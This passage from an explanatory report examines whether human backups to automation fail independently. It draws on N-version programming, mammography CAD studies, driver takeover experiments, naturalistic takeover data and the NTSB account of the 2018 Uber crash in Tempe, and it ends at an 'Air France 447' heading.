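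Ron, Baudry and Monperrus (2026), in *N-Version Programming with Coding Agents*, repeated the experiment with 48 programs written by AI coding agents. They counted 429 tests on which at least two programs failed, compared with the 115 expected if the programs had failed independently. They traced many of the shared failures to difficult or ambiguous parts of the specification. *A Systematic Methodology for Evaluating Failure Independence in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) reports a similar pattern for twelve models and 224 programming problems. Majority voting gave less than half the improvement it would have given if the models had failed independently.

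Redundancy still helped in these experiments. With Knight and Leveson's programs, groups of three that decided by majority vote were on average about ten times as reliable as single programs. In the experiment by Ron and colleagues, voting in groups of three cut the average number of failures from 387 to 131. When covariance is positive, a second barrier improves reliability less than the product rule predicts, but it usually still improves it.

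The ratios of about 10 and 4 are not estimates for human backups, because programmers who work from one specification have more in common than a driver and a camera do. Two findings do carry over. Keeping the teams apart did not make their failures independent, and researchers could find this out only by counting joint failures.

### When the person's strengths are different

The covariance can be negative if the automation and the person find different things hard. Littlewood and Miller (1989), in *Conceptual modeling of coincident failures in multiversion software*, extended the earlier model to programs developed by different methods. Each method has its own difficulty function, so an input that causes most programs developed by one method to fail may be easy for those developed by another. They proved that such programs could in theory fail together less often than if their failures were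 independent.

Joint failures would be much rarer in the worked example if the 1 per cent of situations that are hard for the person were different from the 1 per cent that are hard for the automation. For example, the automation might give up in 10 per cent of situations with a police officer directing traffic, where the person fails only 1 per cent of the time, as in ordinary driving. The person might fail half the time when the vehicle ahead brakes suddenly, which the automation handles as well as ordinary driving. The automation would still give up in 0.11 per cent of all situations and the person would still fail in 1.49 per cent, so the average rates would not distinguish this car from the original, but joint failures would fall from 501 in a million situations to about 11.

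Real automation encounters both kinds of situation. Suppose that 1 per cent of situations involve fog, which is hard for both the car and the person, and another 1 per cent involve police officers, who are hard only for the car. The person then takes over about 2,100 times in a million situations and fails about 511 times, or 24 per cent. That is about half the 46 per cent in the first example, and the coincident-failure ratio falls from 31 to 16. Both figures improve because they now include the successful takeovers at junctions with police officers, but the fog still causes 500 joint failures.

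Littlewood and colleagues doubted that anyone could justify assuming a negative covariance in a real application. Estimates from two software experiments gave one positive correlation and one negative, and the negative case was rather contrived. They also warned against choosing a backup only because its weaknesses are different. A backup that fails often enough everywhere can be worse than a more reliable one that shares some of the first system's weaknesses. People differ more from machines than programs differ from each other, which makes a low covariance more plausible, but whether human reviewers err differently from AI has to be measured.

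### When the machine's failure affects the person

A person's chance of failing in a given situation often depends on whether the automation really failed or somebody staged the handover, though we have so far assumed it doesn't. In a staged handover, the car might be in the middle of its lane with a working display. In a real one, it might already be drifting, and if the automation fails silently, the person gets no takeover request.

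Write h*(x) for the chance that the person fails in situation x after the automation has actually failed there. The joint failure rate then has three parts:

P(both fail) = E[a] × E[h] + Cov(a, h) + E[a × (h* − h)]

The last part is the extra joint failure caused by the way the automation fails. In the worked example, suppose drivers fail 50 per cent of staged takeovers in fog but 70 per cent of real ones, because the car has already started to drift. Joint failures in fog then rise from 500 to 700 in a million. The last part can also be negative. If the car slows down visibly before the automation hands over control, the driver gets a warning that is missing from a sudden staged handover.

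Mammography offers some evidence of how large this effect can be. A computer may mark suspicious areas on a breast X-ray before a human reader decides whether to recall the woman for more tests. Unlike in a takeover, the reader examines every X-ray, but is still supposed to catch cancers that the computer has not marked. In *Human-machine diversity in the use of computerised advisory systems*, Strigini, Povyakalo and Alberdi (2003) first modelled the computer and reader as searching separately, which gave the covariance formula. They then rejected that model as too restrictive, because a reader who sees the marks and the X-ray together may search differently. Their second model has one failure rate for readers when the computer has marked the cancer and another when it has not.

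They illustrated it with invented figures of a realistic size. All the cases in the table are women who have cancer:

| | Easy cases | Difficult cases |
|---|---|---|
| Share of cases in ordinary screening | 90% | 10% |
| Computer misses the cancer | 7% | 41% |
| Reader fails when the computer has marked it | 14% | 40% |
| Reader fails when the computer has missed it | 18% | 90% |

With these figures, the reader and computer together miss 18.9% of the cancers. Suppose the designers can cut the computer's misses tenfold for either the easy or the difficult cases, but not both. Cutting them for the difficult cases lowers the combined miss rate to 17.1%, while cutting them for the easy cases lowers it only to 18.7%, even though easy cases are nine times as common.

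The last two rows show why. A miss by the computer raises the reader's failure rate by 4 percentage points in easy cases and by 50 points in difficult ones. Strigini and colleagues call this increase an importance index because it indicates how much the computer's success matters to the result. The figures also imply that, without better readers, improving the computer could not reduce the overall failure rate below 16.6 per cent. Even if the computer never missed a cancer, readers would still fail in 14 per cent of easy cases and 40 per cent of difficult ones.

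The calculation is valid only if the readers behave the same way after the improvement. Strigini and colleagues warned that readers might become less attentive if they noticed the computer missing fewer cancers, although cancers are so rare in screening that readers might not notice.

They also pointed out that a large importance index has two possible explanations. The computer's miss might mislead the reader, or the "difficult" group might mix cancers that the computer and the reader both usually find with cancers that both usually miss. This shared difficulty within the group would make readers do worse after a computer miss even if they ignored the computer completely, and fixing the computer would then help much less than the table suggests.

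In *Effects of incorrect CAD output on human decision making in mammography* (2004), Alberdi, Povyakalo and colleagues gave 20 readers a set of X-rays that included 30 cancers, 20 of which computer-aided detection (CAD) had missed. On average the readers recalled only 52 per cent of the women with cancer, and they did especially badly on the cancers CAD had not marked. The missing marks might have misled them, or those cancers might simply have been hard to see, so the researchers showed the same X-rays without the computer's marks to 19 other readers.

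The readers without the computer found significantly more cancers, and the difference was greatest for those the computer had missed. Difficulty alone does not explain the first result, and the computer's failures probably made the readers worse. The researchers could not assign readers to the two groups at random, so the groups may have differed in skill. Better qualifications probably do not explain the difference, because only 6 of the 19 readers without the computer were radiologists, compared with 12 of the 20 with it.

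*Augmentation or erosion?* describes an experiment by Dratsch and colleagues that also suggests automated suggestions strongly influence the person checking them. Twenty-seven radiologists rated 50 mammograms with suggestions that they believed came from a new AI product. The first ten suggestions were always correct, to build trust, and 12 of the other 40 were wrong. Very experienced radiologists rated 82 per cent of the mammograms correctly when the suggestion was right and 46 per cent when it was wrong. Inexperienced radiologists rated 80 and 20 per cent correctly. The suggestions were simulated, so the errors did not come from a real model failing on difficult images. Shared difficulty is therefore a less likely explanation than it would be with a working product, but 12 errors in 40 suggestions after a perfect start is also unlike ordinary use.

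Whether a checker is independent thus depends on which system it is checking and how the two work together. Ghanem notes that the same checker may be independent of one system and correlated with another, and that a person who reads the machine's output before forming their own view is no longer independent of it. A radiologist's error rate when working alone is not enough to determine how well that radiologist will catch a particular computer's mistakes.

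### What two average rates can establish

Analysts still estimate joint reliability by multiplying average rates. In *Beyond single-channel agentic benchmarking*, Radpour (2026) argues that AI models too inaccurate to work alone could still make laboratories safer as a second check on human researchers. One calculation multiplies a person's 20 per cent miss rate for hazards by an AI model's 40 per cent miss rate to get a joint miss rate of 8 per cent.

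If the AI misses 40 per cent of hazards and the person misses 20 per cent, the joint rate, meaning the share that both miss, could be anywhere from 0 to 20 per cent. Out of 100 hazards, the person's 20 misses might all be among the 60 that the AI catches, so that no hazard is missed by both. Or they might all be among the 40 that the AI misses, so that the pair misses 20, as many as the person would alone. In general, the joint rate can be no higher than the smaller of the two rates. The lowest it can be is the sum of the two rates minus 100 per cent, or zero if that is negative.

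Radpour's paper says that an AI model with modest accuracy can greatly reduce the risk when its errors are only weakly correlated with the person's. It describes correlated errors as "the most dangerous regime", for instance when people accept wrong AI output uncritically. But it also maintains that an AI model in an advisory role makes errors largely unrelated to human lapses of attention. It gives the plausible reasons that a model does not get tired at night or grow used to a hazard it has seen every day. These reasons do not apply to hazards that are hard for anyone to recognise, and the paper does not measure how often the person and the model miss the same hazard.

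A weaker version of the argument still holds. If the AI catches even one hazard that the person would have missed, and the person works as carefully as before, the laboratory is safer. The gain may not be the 12 percentage points that the multiplication suggests, because it depends on how much the hazards missed by the person and the AI overlap. Even the upper limit of 20 per cent holds only if the person still misses no more than 20 hazards. Somebody who relaxes because the AI is checking might miss 30, and the pair could then do worse than the person did alone.

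The bounds are even less informative for a rare failure. For the car that fails once in 1,000 demands and the driver who fails once in 10, the joint failure rate could be anywhere from zero to 1 in 1,000, where the driver fails every time the car does. The two average rates therefore do not guarantee that the backup helps.

### Measuring the conditional failure rate

If analysts have measured how often the person fails when the automation has failed, they can multiply that rate by the automation's own failure rate to get the joint failure rate. They do not need to assume independence or know why the failures are related. Without such data, human reliability analysts often use standard rules to adjust the person's failure rate for dependence.

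In *Human–AI interaction in a cancer-enriched double-reading breast screening cohort* (Sossavi, Tardy and colleagues, 2026), either a radiologist or an AI system marked each mammogram, and a second radiologist then reviewed it. The study included 368 double readings of a breast with cancer. The first reader missed the cancer in 52 of them, and the second reader also missed it in 32 of those 52 (62 per cent). When the first reader had found the cancer, the second missed it in only 13 of 316 readings (4 per cent).

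In total, the second readers missed 45 of the 368, about 12 per cent. Applying that rate to the first reader's 52 misses, as the product rule does, gives about 6 expected joint misses, so the coincident-failure ratio is about 5. This ratio combines AI and human first readers, and it doesn't isolate the effect of shared difficulty because the second readers could see the first reader's marks. The cause of the joint misses doesn't affect an estimate of how often this arrangement misses a cancer, but it matters for improving the arrangement, because hiding the marks would help only if they contributed to the joint misses.

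Sossavi and colleagues could count 52 misses because they deliberately included many women with cancer. Failures of good automation are much rarer. Suppose a company wants to show, with 95 per cent confidence, that drivers fail in fewer than 10 per cent of handovers. It needs at least 29 successful takeovers in a row, because if the true failure rate were 10 per cent, the chance of such a run would be 0.9^29, or 4.7 per cent. If one driver fails, the company needs 46 takeovers in all. To show a rate below 1 per cent takes about 299 successes without a failure, and below 0.1 per cent takes about 3,000.

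The car in the worked example hands over about 1,100 times in a million situations, so it would have to meet about 26,000 situations to produce 29 handovers and about 270,000 to produce 299. The handovers should also involve many different drivers, because 29 successes by one excellent driver are little evidence about the others. The count may have to start again when the software changes. Littlewood and colleagues say the conservative course is to treat a corrected program as a new one, because a correction can introduce new faults.

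Software engineers can sometimes run that many tests. According to Littlewood and colleagues, the software that shuts down the Sizewell B nuclear reactor in an emergency handled about 46,000 test demands without a failure. This supports a failure rate below 1 in 10,000 with 99 per cent confidence. A computer can run tests day and night, and earlier tests do not prepare the software for later ones. Drivers have to sit through long uneventful periods before each test, and after a few surprises they expect the next.

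Staging takeovers is faster than waiting for the automation to fail, but it can measure the wrong rate. Suppose researchers stage 29 takeovers at random moments in the worked example's car. The driver fails at 1.49 per cent of random moments, so there is about a 65 per cent chance that all 29 takeovers succeed. If they all do, the researchers would report with 95 per cent confidence that the failure rate is below 10 per cent. That limit is valid for random moments, which include almost no fog, but drivers fail in 46 per cent of real handovers.

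A better plan is to stage many takeovers in each type of situation and weight the results by how often the automation hands over there in real use. In the worked example, weighting the ordinary rate of 1 per cent by 99 handovers and the fog rate of 50 per cent by 1,000 gives the correct 46 per cent. Strigini and colleagues used the same kind of weighting to predict results in ordinary screening, where 10 per cent of the cancers were difficult, from a trial in which 20 per cent were. The predicted proportion of missed cancers fell from 0.235 to 0.189, with no change in the computer or the readers. For the weighting to work, each group must contain situations of similar difficulty, and the staged failures must resemble the real ones.

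People must also behave in the trial as they do in ordinary use, which becomes less likely as researchers add more failures. Alberdi and colleagues needed more failures because the original trial of the mammography aid included only about 16 cancers that the computer had missed. They raised the computer's miss rate to two-thirds of the cancers. To keep readers from noticing how often the aid failed and changing how they used it, they kept the numbers of cases and correctly marked cancers close to those in the earlier trial.

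## How well do drivers take over in experiments and on the road?

Most measurements of drivers' takeovers come from simulators, where researchers can repeat the same emergency with many people without hurting anyone. Simulators also limit what the results can show, because the drivers know they are in an experiment and the researchers script the failures.

### Inside a simulator experiment

*Adaptive Time Budgets for Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transition* (2025) describes a typical experiment at Delft University of Technology. The automation drives at 100 km/h while a secondary task keeps the driver's mind off the road. In this experiment it was the n-back task, which involves deciding whether each item in a sequence matches the one a set number of steps earlier. After a random 30 to 60 seconds of automated driving, the system issues a takeover request. Each driver takes over nine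 times, rating their own performance after each takeover and taking breaks in between.

The time budget is the time between the takeover request and the moment the car would hit the obstacle or reach the limit of its automation. The takeover time is the time between the request and the driver's first action. Researchers often count the driver as having acted once the steering wheel has turned more than 2 degrees or the brake pedal has moved more than 10 per cent of its range. A driver with a budget of seven seconds who first brakes after three has four seconds left to avoid the obstacle.

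Researchers change one or two conditions and keep the others the same. In *A Study on the Entire Take-Over Process-Based Emergency Obstacle Avoidance Behavior* (Li, Xuan and Li, 2023), each of the 40 drivers took over once in every combination of two traffic densities and two time budgets, 3 and 5 seconds.

Takeover time measures only how soon the driver first acts. A driver who swerves into an occupied lane after 1.5 seconds gets a better time than one who checks the mirror and changes lanes smoothly after three. *Multidimensional Assessment of Takeover Performance in Conditionally Automated Driving* (2025) therefore scores the quality of a takeover separately from its speed. One common measure of quality is the minimum time-to-collision. Time-to-collision is how long two vehicles would take to collide at their current speeds, and researchers record the lowest value it reaches. Liang, Calvert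 and van Lint (2026), in *Towards Safe and Comfortable Vehicle Control Transitions*, found 38 indicators of how well a takeover went and no accepted standard among them, so results on speed are easier to combine than results on quality.

### What makes drivers quick or slow

The largest collection of results on how quickly drivers take over is *Determinants of take-over time from automated driving* (Zhang, de Winter and colleagues, 2019). It covers 520 mean or median takeover times from 129 studies with 4,556 participants. Only five of the studies used a real car. The average was 2.72 seconds, but the means for individual conditions ranged from 0.69 to 19.79 seconds.

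To find out what caused these differences, they compared pairs of conditions within the same study:

| Change in conditions | Average change in mean takeover time |
|---|---|
| Longer time budget instead of a shorter one | +1.35 s |
| Using a handheld device | +1.33 s |
| Eyes closed, instead of alert with no task | +1.19 s |
| Other traffic on the road, instead of none | +0.49 s |
| Visual task with hands free, instead of no task | +0.29 s |
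| Takeover request, instead of none | −0.58 s |
| Second takeover, instead of the first | −1.00 s |
| Request by sound or vibration, instead of a visual signal only | −1.41 s |

The figures for closed eyes, traffic, and sound or vibration each come from five or fewer studies. Handheld devices have a large effect because drivers have to put the device down and move their hands back to the wheel.

The effect of a second takeover matters when applying the averages to real driving. In 92 of the 129 studies, the same people drove in several conditions, so many of the takeover times come from drivers who had taken over a few minutes earlier. An owner whose car has driven itself without trouble for months has had no such practice.

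Drivers also took over faster when the situation was more urgent. They took an average of 3.95 seconds when no collision was foreseeable or the time budget was at least 15 seconds, 3.03 seconds at medium urgency, and 2.25 seconds when a collision was at most about eight seconds away. This seems to contradict the idea that people do badly in the situations that automation can't handle.

Zhang and colleagues explained this by distinguishing drivers' ability to respond quickly from their motivation to. A driver with plenty of time may check the mirrors and adjust the seat before taking the wheel, so the longer time reflects a sensible choice rather than poor performance. Likewise, a short time is not evidence of a safe takeover. Zhang and colleagues cited studies in which drivers with little time responded quickly but braked or steered dangerously hard.

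They also warned against using their results to estimate the chance of a crash, which depends on the slowest drivers. Conditions with longer mean takeover times tended to have a wider spread (a correlation of 0.82), so the mean gives some indication of how slow the slowest drivers are. But the mean leaves out drivers who never responded. If nine drivers in ten take over after 2.5 seconds and the tenth does nothing, the mean takeover time is 2.5 seconds and the failure rate is at least 10 per cent.

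### Faster takeovers with less time left

Drivers who have less time to take over respond sooner, but they make up only part of the lost time. In an experiment by Gold and colleagues, reviewed by Liang and colleagues, drivers at 120 km/h first acted after an average of 2.10 seconds when they had a budget of five seconds, and after 2.89 seconds when they had seven. With the shorter budget, they acted 0.8 seconds sooner but had only 2.9 seconds left, compared with 4.1 seconds with the longer one. The difference in remaining time is greater when the shorter budget is very short. Wu and colleagues tested four budgets from 3 to 15 seconds. Drivers took over after an average of 2.07 seconds when they had three seconds, and after 2.98 seconds when they had seven, which left 0.9 and 4.0 seconds to carry out the manoeuvre.

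Liang and colleagues reviewed 100 articles and concluded that drivers given very short time budgets take over quickly but poorly, because they over-react, and in the worst case they crash. Longer budgets improve takeovers up to a point, but if the request comes too early, a driver may see nothing wrong and ignore it as a false alarm. The reviewers describe this relationship as an inverted U. They based it on the general pattern of the literature and did not fit it to data, so it does not identify the best budget. The studies they tabulated recommended anything from 5 to 15 seconds, which is one reason they favour budgets that adapt to the driver and the situation.

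Urgency can therefore make the automation and the driver fail together even when the scene is easy to understand. If a car's sensors detect a stopped lorry late, the car is less likely to be able to deal with it, and the driver's time budget is shorter. The driver will probably respond faster than average but still be more likely to crash.

### Fog, rain and heavy traffic

*A Review of Methods for Predicting Driver Take-Over Time* points out that bad weather and complex traffic can both trigger a handover and affect the driver. Several experiments have varied these conditions to see how drivers respond.

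The evidence on fog is mixed. *Examining the Effects of Visibility and Time Headway on the Takeover Risk* (2022) reports a simulator experiment in which 30 drivers each took over 18 times while following another car at 80 km/h. Half of the takeovers were in clear weather and half in light fog, with 140 metres of visibility. The fog did not significantly affect how quickly drivers took over or how close they came to a collision.

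But the car ahead was never more than four seconds away, about 89 metres at that speed, so the drivers could see it and its brake lights through the fog. The result applies to fog that does not hide the hazard, and fog that makes a car's automation hand over control may well be thicker. The researchers recommended testing lower visibility and noted that earlier experiments with fog had produced conflicting results.

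They also varied what the car ahead did when the request came. After pressing the button that switched off the automation, drivers took an average of 5.29 seconds to brake, accelerate or steer if the car ahead kept its speed, 3.65 seconds if it braked moderately and 2.73 seconds if it braked hard. The odds of coming within 1.5 seconds of a collision were 2.8 times as high with hard braking as with moderate braking, so the most urgent takeovers were both the fastest and the most dangerous, as in the review by Liang and colleagues. Of the 360 takeovers behind a braking car, 12 (3.3 per cent) ended in a collision.

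Rain and snow had a clearer effect in *Analysing the effect of gender on the human–machine interaction*, in which 33 women and 43 men had to take over and avoid a stationary car. Both groups took over more slowly and less well in bad weather than in clear weather. Rain and snow also make real roads slippery, so even a prompt and sensible manoeuvre may not work as well.

Heavy traffic also slows takeovers. Liang and colleagues tabulate an experiment by Körber and colleagues in which drivers had seven seconds to take over. Young drivers with no secondary task took 2.58 seconds in light traffic, 3.32 in medium traffic and 3.52 in heavy traffic. Older drivers took 2.41, 3.41 and 3.41 seconds. Both groups took about one second longer in heavy traffic than in light traffic, presumably because they had to check whether the next lane was free.

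### When no request comes

In nearly all the experiments described so far, drivers received a request to take over. Silent failures, which come without a request, are harder to study because a driver who expects one will watch for it. Wang, He and colleagues (2026), in *From Awareness to Intent*, put 48 drivers in a simulated Level 2 car that failed to detect hazards such as a pedestrian stepping out from behind an advertising board. Each driver met six of these failures. Drivers did nothing in 32 (about 15 per cent) of the 218 failures that the researchers analysed.

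Drivers were significantly less likely to take over at night than by day, and less likely when the hazard was hidden at first than when it was visible throughout. When they did take over, they had on average 0.59 seconds less to spare at night than by day, and 1.06 seconds more when the hazard was visible throughout than when it was hidden at first. Muscle recordings suggested that drivers were more often preparing to act at night, but this did not make up for the darkness.

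The true failure rate in these scenes was probably higher than 15 per cent. Wang and colleagues counted a takeover as successful if the driver turned the wheel by more than 10 degrees or pressed the brake by more than 10 per cent before the collision. The simulator then skipped the rest of the scene, so nobody knows whether the driver would have avoided the hazard. Some drivers probably would have hit it, because they had an average of only 1.1 seconds left. The drivers had also practised with a silent failure beforehand, and three-quarters of them had a display that showed what the car had detected, where it planned to go, or both. However, some drivers may have been less careful than on a real road because nobody can get hurt in a simulator.

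Other experiments give very different failure rates. The review *Behavioral Research and Practical Models of Drivers' Attention* (2021) cites one in which 75 per cent of participants could not keep the car in its lane after the automation switched off without warning. In another, drivers left their lane even though they were watching the road. The researchers set different tasks and counted different things as failure, so an analyst cannot compare these rates directly or average them into one rate for silent failures.

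How the car divides the steering between the driver and the automation also seems to affect how well drivers take over. George, Suryana and colleagues (2026), in *Linking Behaviour and Perception to Evaluate Meaningful Human Control*, had 24 drivers overtake slower traffic in a simulator while the car steered towards a motorcyclist it had not detected. In one mode, the automation steered alone until the driver turned the wheel with enough force to switch it off. In the other, the driver and the automation both applied force to the wheel throughout. Drivers reacted sooner and kept a larger minimum time-to-collision when they shared the steering.

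Part of the difference in reaction times may come from the method, because the researchers had to detect the driver's first response differently in the two modes. The difference in time-to-collision was smaller but does not have this problem. All the drivers knew that the automation might cause collisions, met a failure on every automated drive, and could not use the brakes. George and colleagues call their results preliminary. If the results are confirmed, a driver's conditional failure rate depends partly on how much of the driving they were doing when the automation failed.

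### What 16,446 real takeovers show

Recordings from ordinary driving avoid many of these problems. Wang and Zhou (2026), in *Driver Takeovers and Longitudinal Responses Analysis from Naturalistic Driving*, collected 16,446 clips of takeovers by 364 drivers in 99 car models with Level 2 assistance. The assistance ends midway through each 20-second clip. Drivers often take over to turn, change lanes or stop at a red light, rather than because of a failure. Wang and Zhou excluded these cases, leaving 6,206 takeovers in which the car was only keeping its lane or following another vehicle.

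In 65.6 per cent of the takeovers with braking or steering, the driver started to act while the assistance was still on, so the end of the assistance cannot have prompted the driver. This supports the view that people notice problems themselves and do not just wait for the machine to hand over.

The driver typically acted only 0.08 seconds before the assistance ended, which makes the order of events weaker evidence than it seems. Pressing the brake usually switches the assistance off, so the order depends partly on how quickly the software responds to the pedal. Some drivers may also have been reacting to a warning, or may simply have wanted to drive.

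Wang and Zhou found better evidence by examining how the car approached the vehicle ahead. They fitted a model to how people braked after taking over, then used it to calculate how a person would have driven during the assisted approach, one second at a time. When the car was closing the gap faster than the model predicted, the assistance was more likely to end in the next quarter of a second. This suggests that drivers step in when the car brakes later than a person would. The effect was real but small, and adding this difference to a statistical model that already included speed and distance hardly improved its predictions.

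The recordings cannot show how often drivers fail to notice a problem, because a clip exists only if a driver took over. The 65.6 per cent figure is a share of takeovers, so it does not measure the share of the automation's failures that drivers catch.

Another result looks much worse for drivers. In 2,031 of the takeovers, the car was still closing on the vehicle ahead when the assistance ended. In 78.5 per cent of these, the minimum time-to-collision was lower in the five seconds after the assistance ended than in the five seconds before. This does not by itself show that the drivers made things worse.

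But the same would happen to an excellent driver. Suppose a car is 30 metres behind a slower one and closing at 10 metres per second, so the time-to-collision is three seconds. The driver brakes at once, but it takes half a second for the brakes to have much effect. By then the gap has shrunk to 25 metres and the time-to-collision to 2.5 seconds. Wang and Zhou give the condition for it to start rising again. With a gap s and a closing speed c, the car has to slow down relative to the vehicle ahead by more than

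c² / s

In the example this is 10²/25, or 4 metres per second squared, which is fairly hard braking. The time-to-collision keeps falling until the driver brakes that hard, even though braking is the right response.

The rest of the data fits this explanation. In takeovers with braking, the average time-to-collision was lowest about 1.2 seconds after the assistance ended. In about three-quarters of the 2,031 cases, the car had stopped closing the gap or the time-to-collision had recovered within five seconds. Drivers' peak braking was also generally harder than the distance and speed required.

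None of this proves that the drivers did well. Some may have intervened later than they should have, and the recordings cannot show what would have happened if the assistance had stayed on. Judging the drivers would require comparing them with people who had been driving all along in similar approaches.

### Ten metres behind a lorry

Some handovers come too late for any driver to respond. In *碰撞前10米辅助驾驶“消失”，接管窗口再引争议*, a report for the Chinese business news outlet Yicai, 黄 (2026) relays a driver's account of a crash on the Shanghai–Kunming expressway. The driver said the car was travelling at 120 km/h when its navigation assistance switched off about 10 metres behind a lorry. The car ran into the back of the lorry.

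At that speed a car covers 10 metres in 0.3 seconds. The lorry was probably moving, which would have given the driver slightly longer. If it was travelling at 80 km/h, the gap would have closed in 0.9 seconds. Both times are far too short for a driver who starts to react only when the assistance ends.

But this was Level 2 assistance, so the driver had to watch the road throughout. Chinese rules require a gap of at least 100 metres at speeds above 100 km/h. If the lorry was doing 80 km/h and had been in the lane all along, the car would have taken about eight seconds to close from 100 metres to 10, long enough for an attentive driver to brake. On this reading, the car and the driver had both failed before the handover, which only revealed the failures. But this is one driver's account, and the report includes no data from the car to check it against.

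The report also quotes Zhu Xichan, a former professor at Tongji University, whose team tested such handovers in a simulator. On average, the crash came 1.7 seconds after the system's prompt, but drivers needed 2.3 seconds to recognise the prompt and take over effectively, which is too long to prevent a crash that soon. Zhang and colleagues found a similar time, 2.25 seconds, for urgent takeovers. The 1.7-second average may come only from trials that ended in a crash, which would make the available time look shorter than it was overall.

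Earlier warnings would require better sensors. Zhu said a warning ten seconds ahead at more than 100 km/h requires the car to recognise an obstacle at 300 to 400 metres. An engineer at a carmaker told the reporter that only the most capable laser sensors on the market can detect objects at 300 metres, and that their range falls to about 150 metres at night or in extreme weather. At 120 km/h, a car covers 150 metres in 4.5 seconds, so darkness would roughly halve the warning a car with these sensors could give of a stationary obstacle. In the experiment by Wang and colleagues, darkness also made drivers less likely to notice a hazard without a warning.

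Li Xiang, the chief executive of the carmaker Li Auto, claimed at a product launch that nearly half of crashes involving driver assistance happen at the moment of takeover. 黄 gives no data for this. Even if the claim is correct, it does not show how often takeovers fail, because it leaves out successful takeovers. If 50 of 100 crashes happened at takeover, drivers might have failed in 50 takeovers out of 500, or in 50 out of a million.

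### Testing the car and the driver on the same scenes

The experiments above cannot measure the covariance between the automation's failures and the driver's, because the researchers decided when the automation would fail. Wang and colleagues, for example, staged the same failures by day and by night. Their results show that drivers have more trouble in the dark, but not whether a real car would also have missed more pedestrians then.

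Wang and Zhou collected recordings of takeovers and reviewed 749 that showed signs of danger, such as a very low time-to-collision. In 323 of them, the car was closing rapidly on a vehicle ahead. In 97 of these, the vehicle was visible in the video but was missing from the recorded sensor data, appeared there late, or did not match the data. In these cases the driver may have reacted to a vehicle that the system had not registered properly, which would mean the scene was harder for the system than for the driver.

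However, the recorded data may differ from what the car's own system was using, and drivers who failed to take over are again missing. To test this directly, researchers would choose scenes in which a particular system had failed and similar scenes in which it had not. They would then stage a takeover in each, with the car behaving as the real one did, and compare how often drivers failed in the two sets of scenes.

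## What do accidents and rescues show about human backups?

In an accident, a machine and a person fail on the same occasion, under real conditions rather than in an experiment. Investigators can often reconstruct when each barrier failed and why, so their reports are good evidence of how failures become linked. The reports can't reliably show how often this happens, because few successful handovers are investigated.

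### A pedestrian in Tempe

On the evening of 18 March 2018, a self-driving test car hit and killed a woman who was pushing a bicycle across a road in Tempe, Arizona. A division of Uber had fitted the car, a Volvo, with experimental automation, and an operator sat in the driver's seat to supervise it. According to *Collision Between Vehicle Controlled by Developmental Automated Driving System and Pedestrian* (2019), a report by the US National Transportation Safety Board (NTSB), the car's radar detected the woman 5.6 seconds before impact, from about 107 metres away.

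On paper, Uber had several ways to prevent such a crash:

| Barrier | How it failed | When |
|---|---|---|
| Automation's normal hazard avoidance | Did not predict that the woman would cross the car's path | 5.6 to 1.2 seconds before impact |
| Automation's emergency braking | Held back for one second, then ruled out | 1.2 to 0.2 seconds before |
| Alert to the operator | Sounded too late to help | 0.2 seconds before |
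| Operator | Looked down, then steered too late | 6 to 0.02 seconds before |
| Volvo's own collision warning and automatic braking | Uber's design switched them off whenever its automation was driving | Before the trip |
| Second operator in the car | Uber had stopped using one | About five months before |
| Video checks on operators | Supervisors rarely made them | Throughout testing |

The software had to classify an object before it could predict the object's movement. It first classified the woman as a vehicle, then switched repeatedly between vehicle, unknown object and bicycle. Each time the classification changed, the software discarded her earlier positions, and with them the evidence that she was moving across the road. It treated unknown objects as stationary, and it predicted that a vehicle or bicycle in the next lane would continue along that lane. Uber's engineers had not programmed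 it to account for pedestrians crossing away from a crosswalk. It did not predict that she would be fully in the car's path until 1.2 seconds before the impact.

The engineers had limited how hard the software could brake (7 metres per second squared) and how quickly it could increase the braking (5 metres per second cubed). If avoiding a collision required more than this, the software held off braking for one second, because Uber wanted to prevent violent braking for false alarms. The delay gave the software time to check that the hazard was real and the operator time to take over, but the operator received no signal that it had begun. When the second was over, the software still could not avoid the collision within its limits. Its designers had not allowed it to brake hard just to make a crash less severe, so it sounded an alert and planned a gentle slowdown.

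The one-second delay probably mattered less than the limits on braking. The car would have needed 1.4 seconds to reach the maximum braking allowed, and only 1.2 seconds remained before impact. A rough calculation suggests that if the software had started braking at once, the car would have hit the woman at about 56 km/h instead of 63.

Volvo's factory system might have done much better. Volvo simulated 20 variations of the woman's movements, assuming that the sensors worked perfectly. The system began braking 1.4 seconds before the moment of the actual impact. In 17 variations, the car avoided her because slowing down gave her time to walk clear. In the other three, it hit her at less than 16 km/h. Uber had disabled the system because its radars used the same frequencies as Uber's own, and because the brakes had no rule for choosing between two sets of commands. The companies solved both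 problems after the crash.

### Was it the darkness?

The crash happened at about 10 pm, but darkness explains little of the car's failure, so it was not a major difficulty shared by the car and the operator. Radar and laser sensors do not need daylight, and the radar detected the woman in time for the car to stop. The software failed because it could not correctly classify her or predict her path.

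Darkness could have mattered more to the operator. In the car's dashboard video, the woman becomes visible only about two seconds before the impact. But NTSB investigators who visited the site at the same time of night found that a person could see considerably further than the video suggests. Four nights after the crash, a police officer drove the same car towards a colleague who wore similar dark clothes and held a bicycle, and saw her from 194 metres away. This test was easier than the operator's task, because the officer was driving at 8 km/h and knew someone would be there.

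The investigators' main estimate was more cautious. They assumed that a driver might not notice the woman until the car came out of a curve, 3.9 seconds before the impact. An attentive driver could still have stopped in time by braking hard within the next 1.9 seconds. Darkness might have left less time to brake, as Wang and colleagues' simulator results suggest, but the operator was not looking at the road for most of those 1.9 seconds.

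The operator looked down about six seconds before the impact and looked up one second before it. Her phone was streaming a television programme, and she had spent 34 per cent of the time the car was moving looking towards where she had put it. Yet on the same trip, 19 minutes before the crash, she took control within three seconds when the automation announced that it was disengaging. That is only one takeover, but it illustrates the difference between responding to a request to take over and noticing a failure that the automation does not announce.

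The NTSB called her distraction a typical effect of automation complacency, the tendency to monitor a system too little when it seldom fails. She had supervised the car on this route 73 times. One could also blame her for breaking Uber's ban on phone use, but Uber had already caught 18 operators using their phones in less than a year, even though supervisors usually checked the videos only after somebody reported a problem. Anyone assessing the operators as a barrier would have had to expect some of them to be looking at a phone.

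An attentive driver would have little difficulty with a woman crossing a street-lit road. The scene was hard mainly for the machine, so the human backup should have been well placed to catch the machine's error. But long monitoring and a late alert linked the human's failure to the machine's.

Uber made the link more dangerous by relying on the same person in several ways. It delayed the software's braking on the assumption that the operator would act, and it switched off the factory braking, which left her to catch whatever Uber's software missed. Uber also stopped using a second operator after a new tablet made it easier to record unusual events. The remaining operator had to watch the road and record events, which sometimes meant looking away from the road to use the tablet.

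### Air France 447

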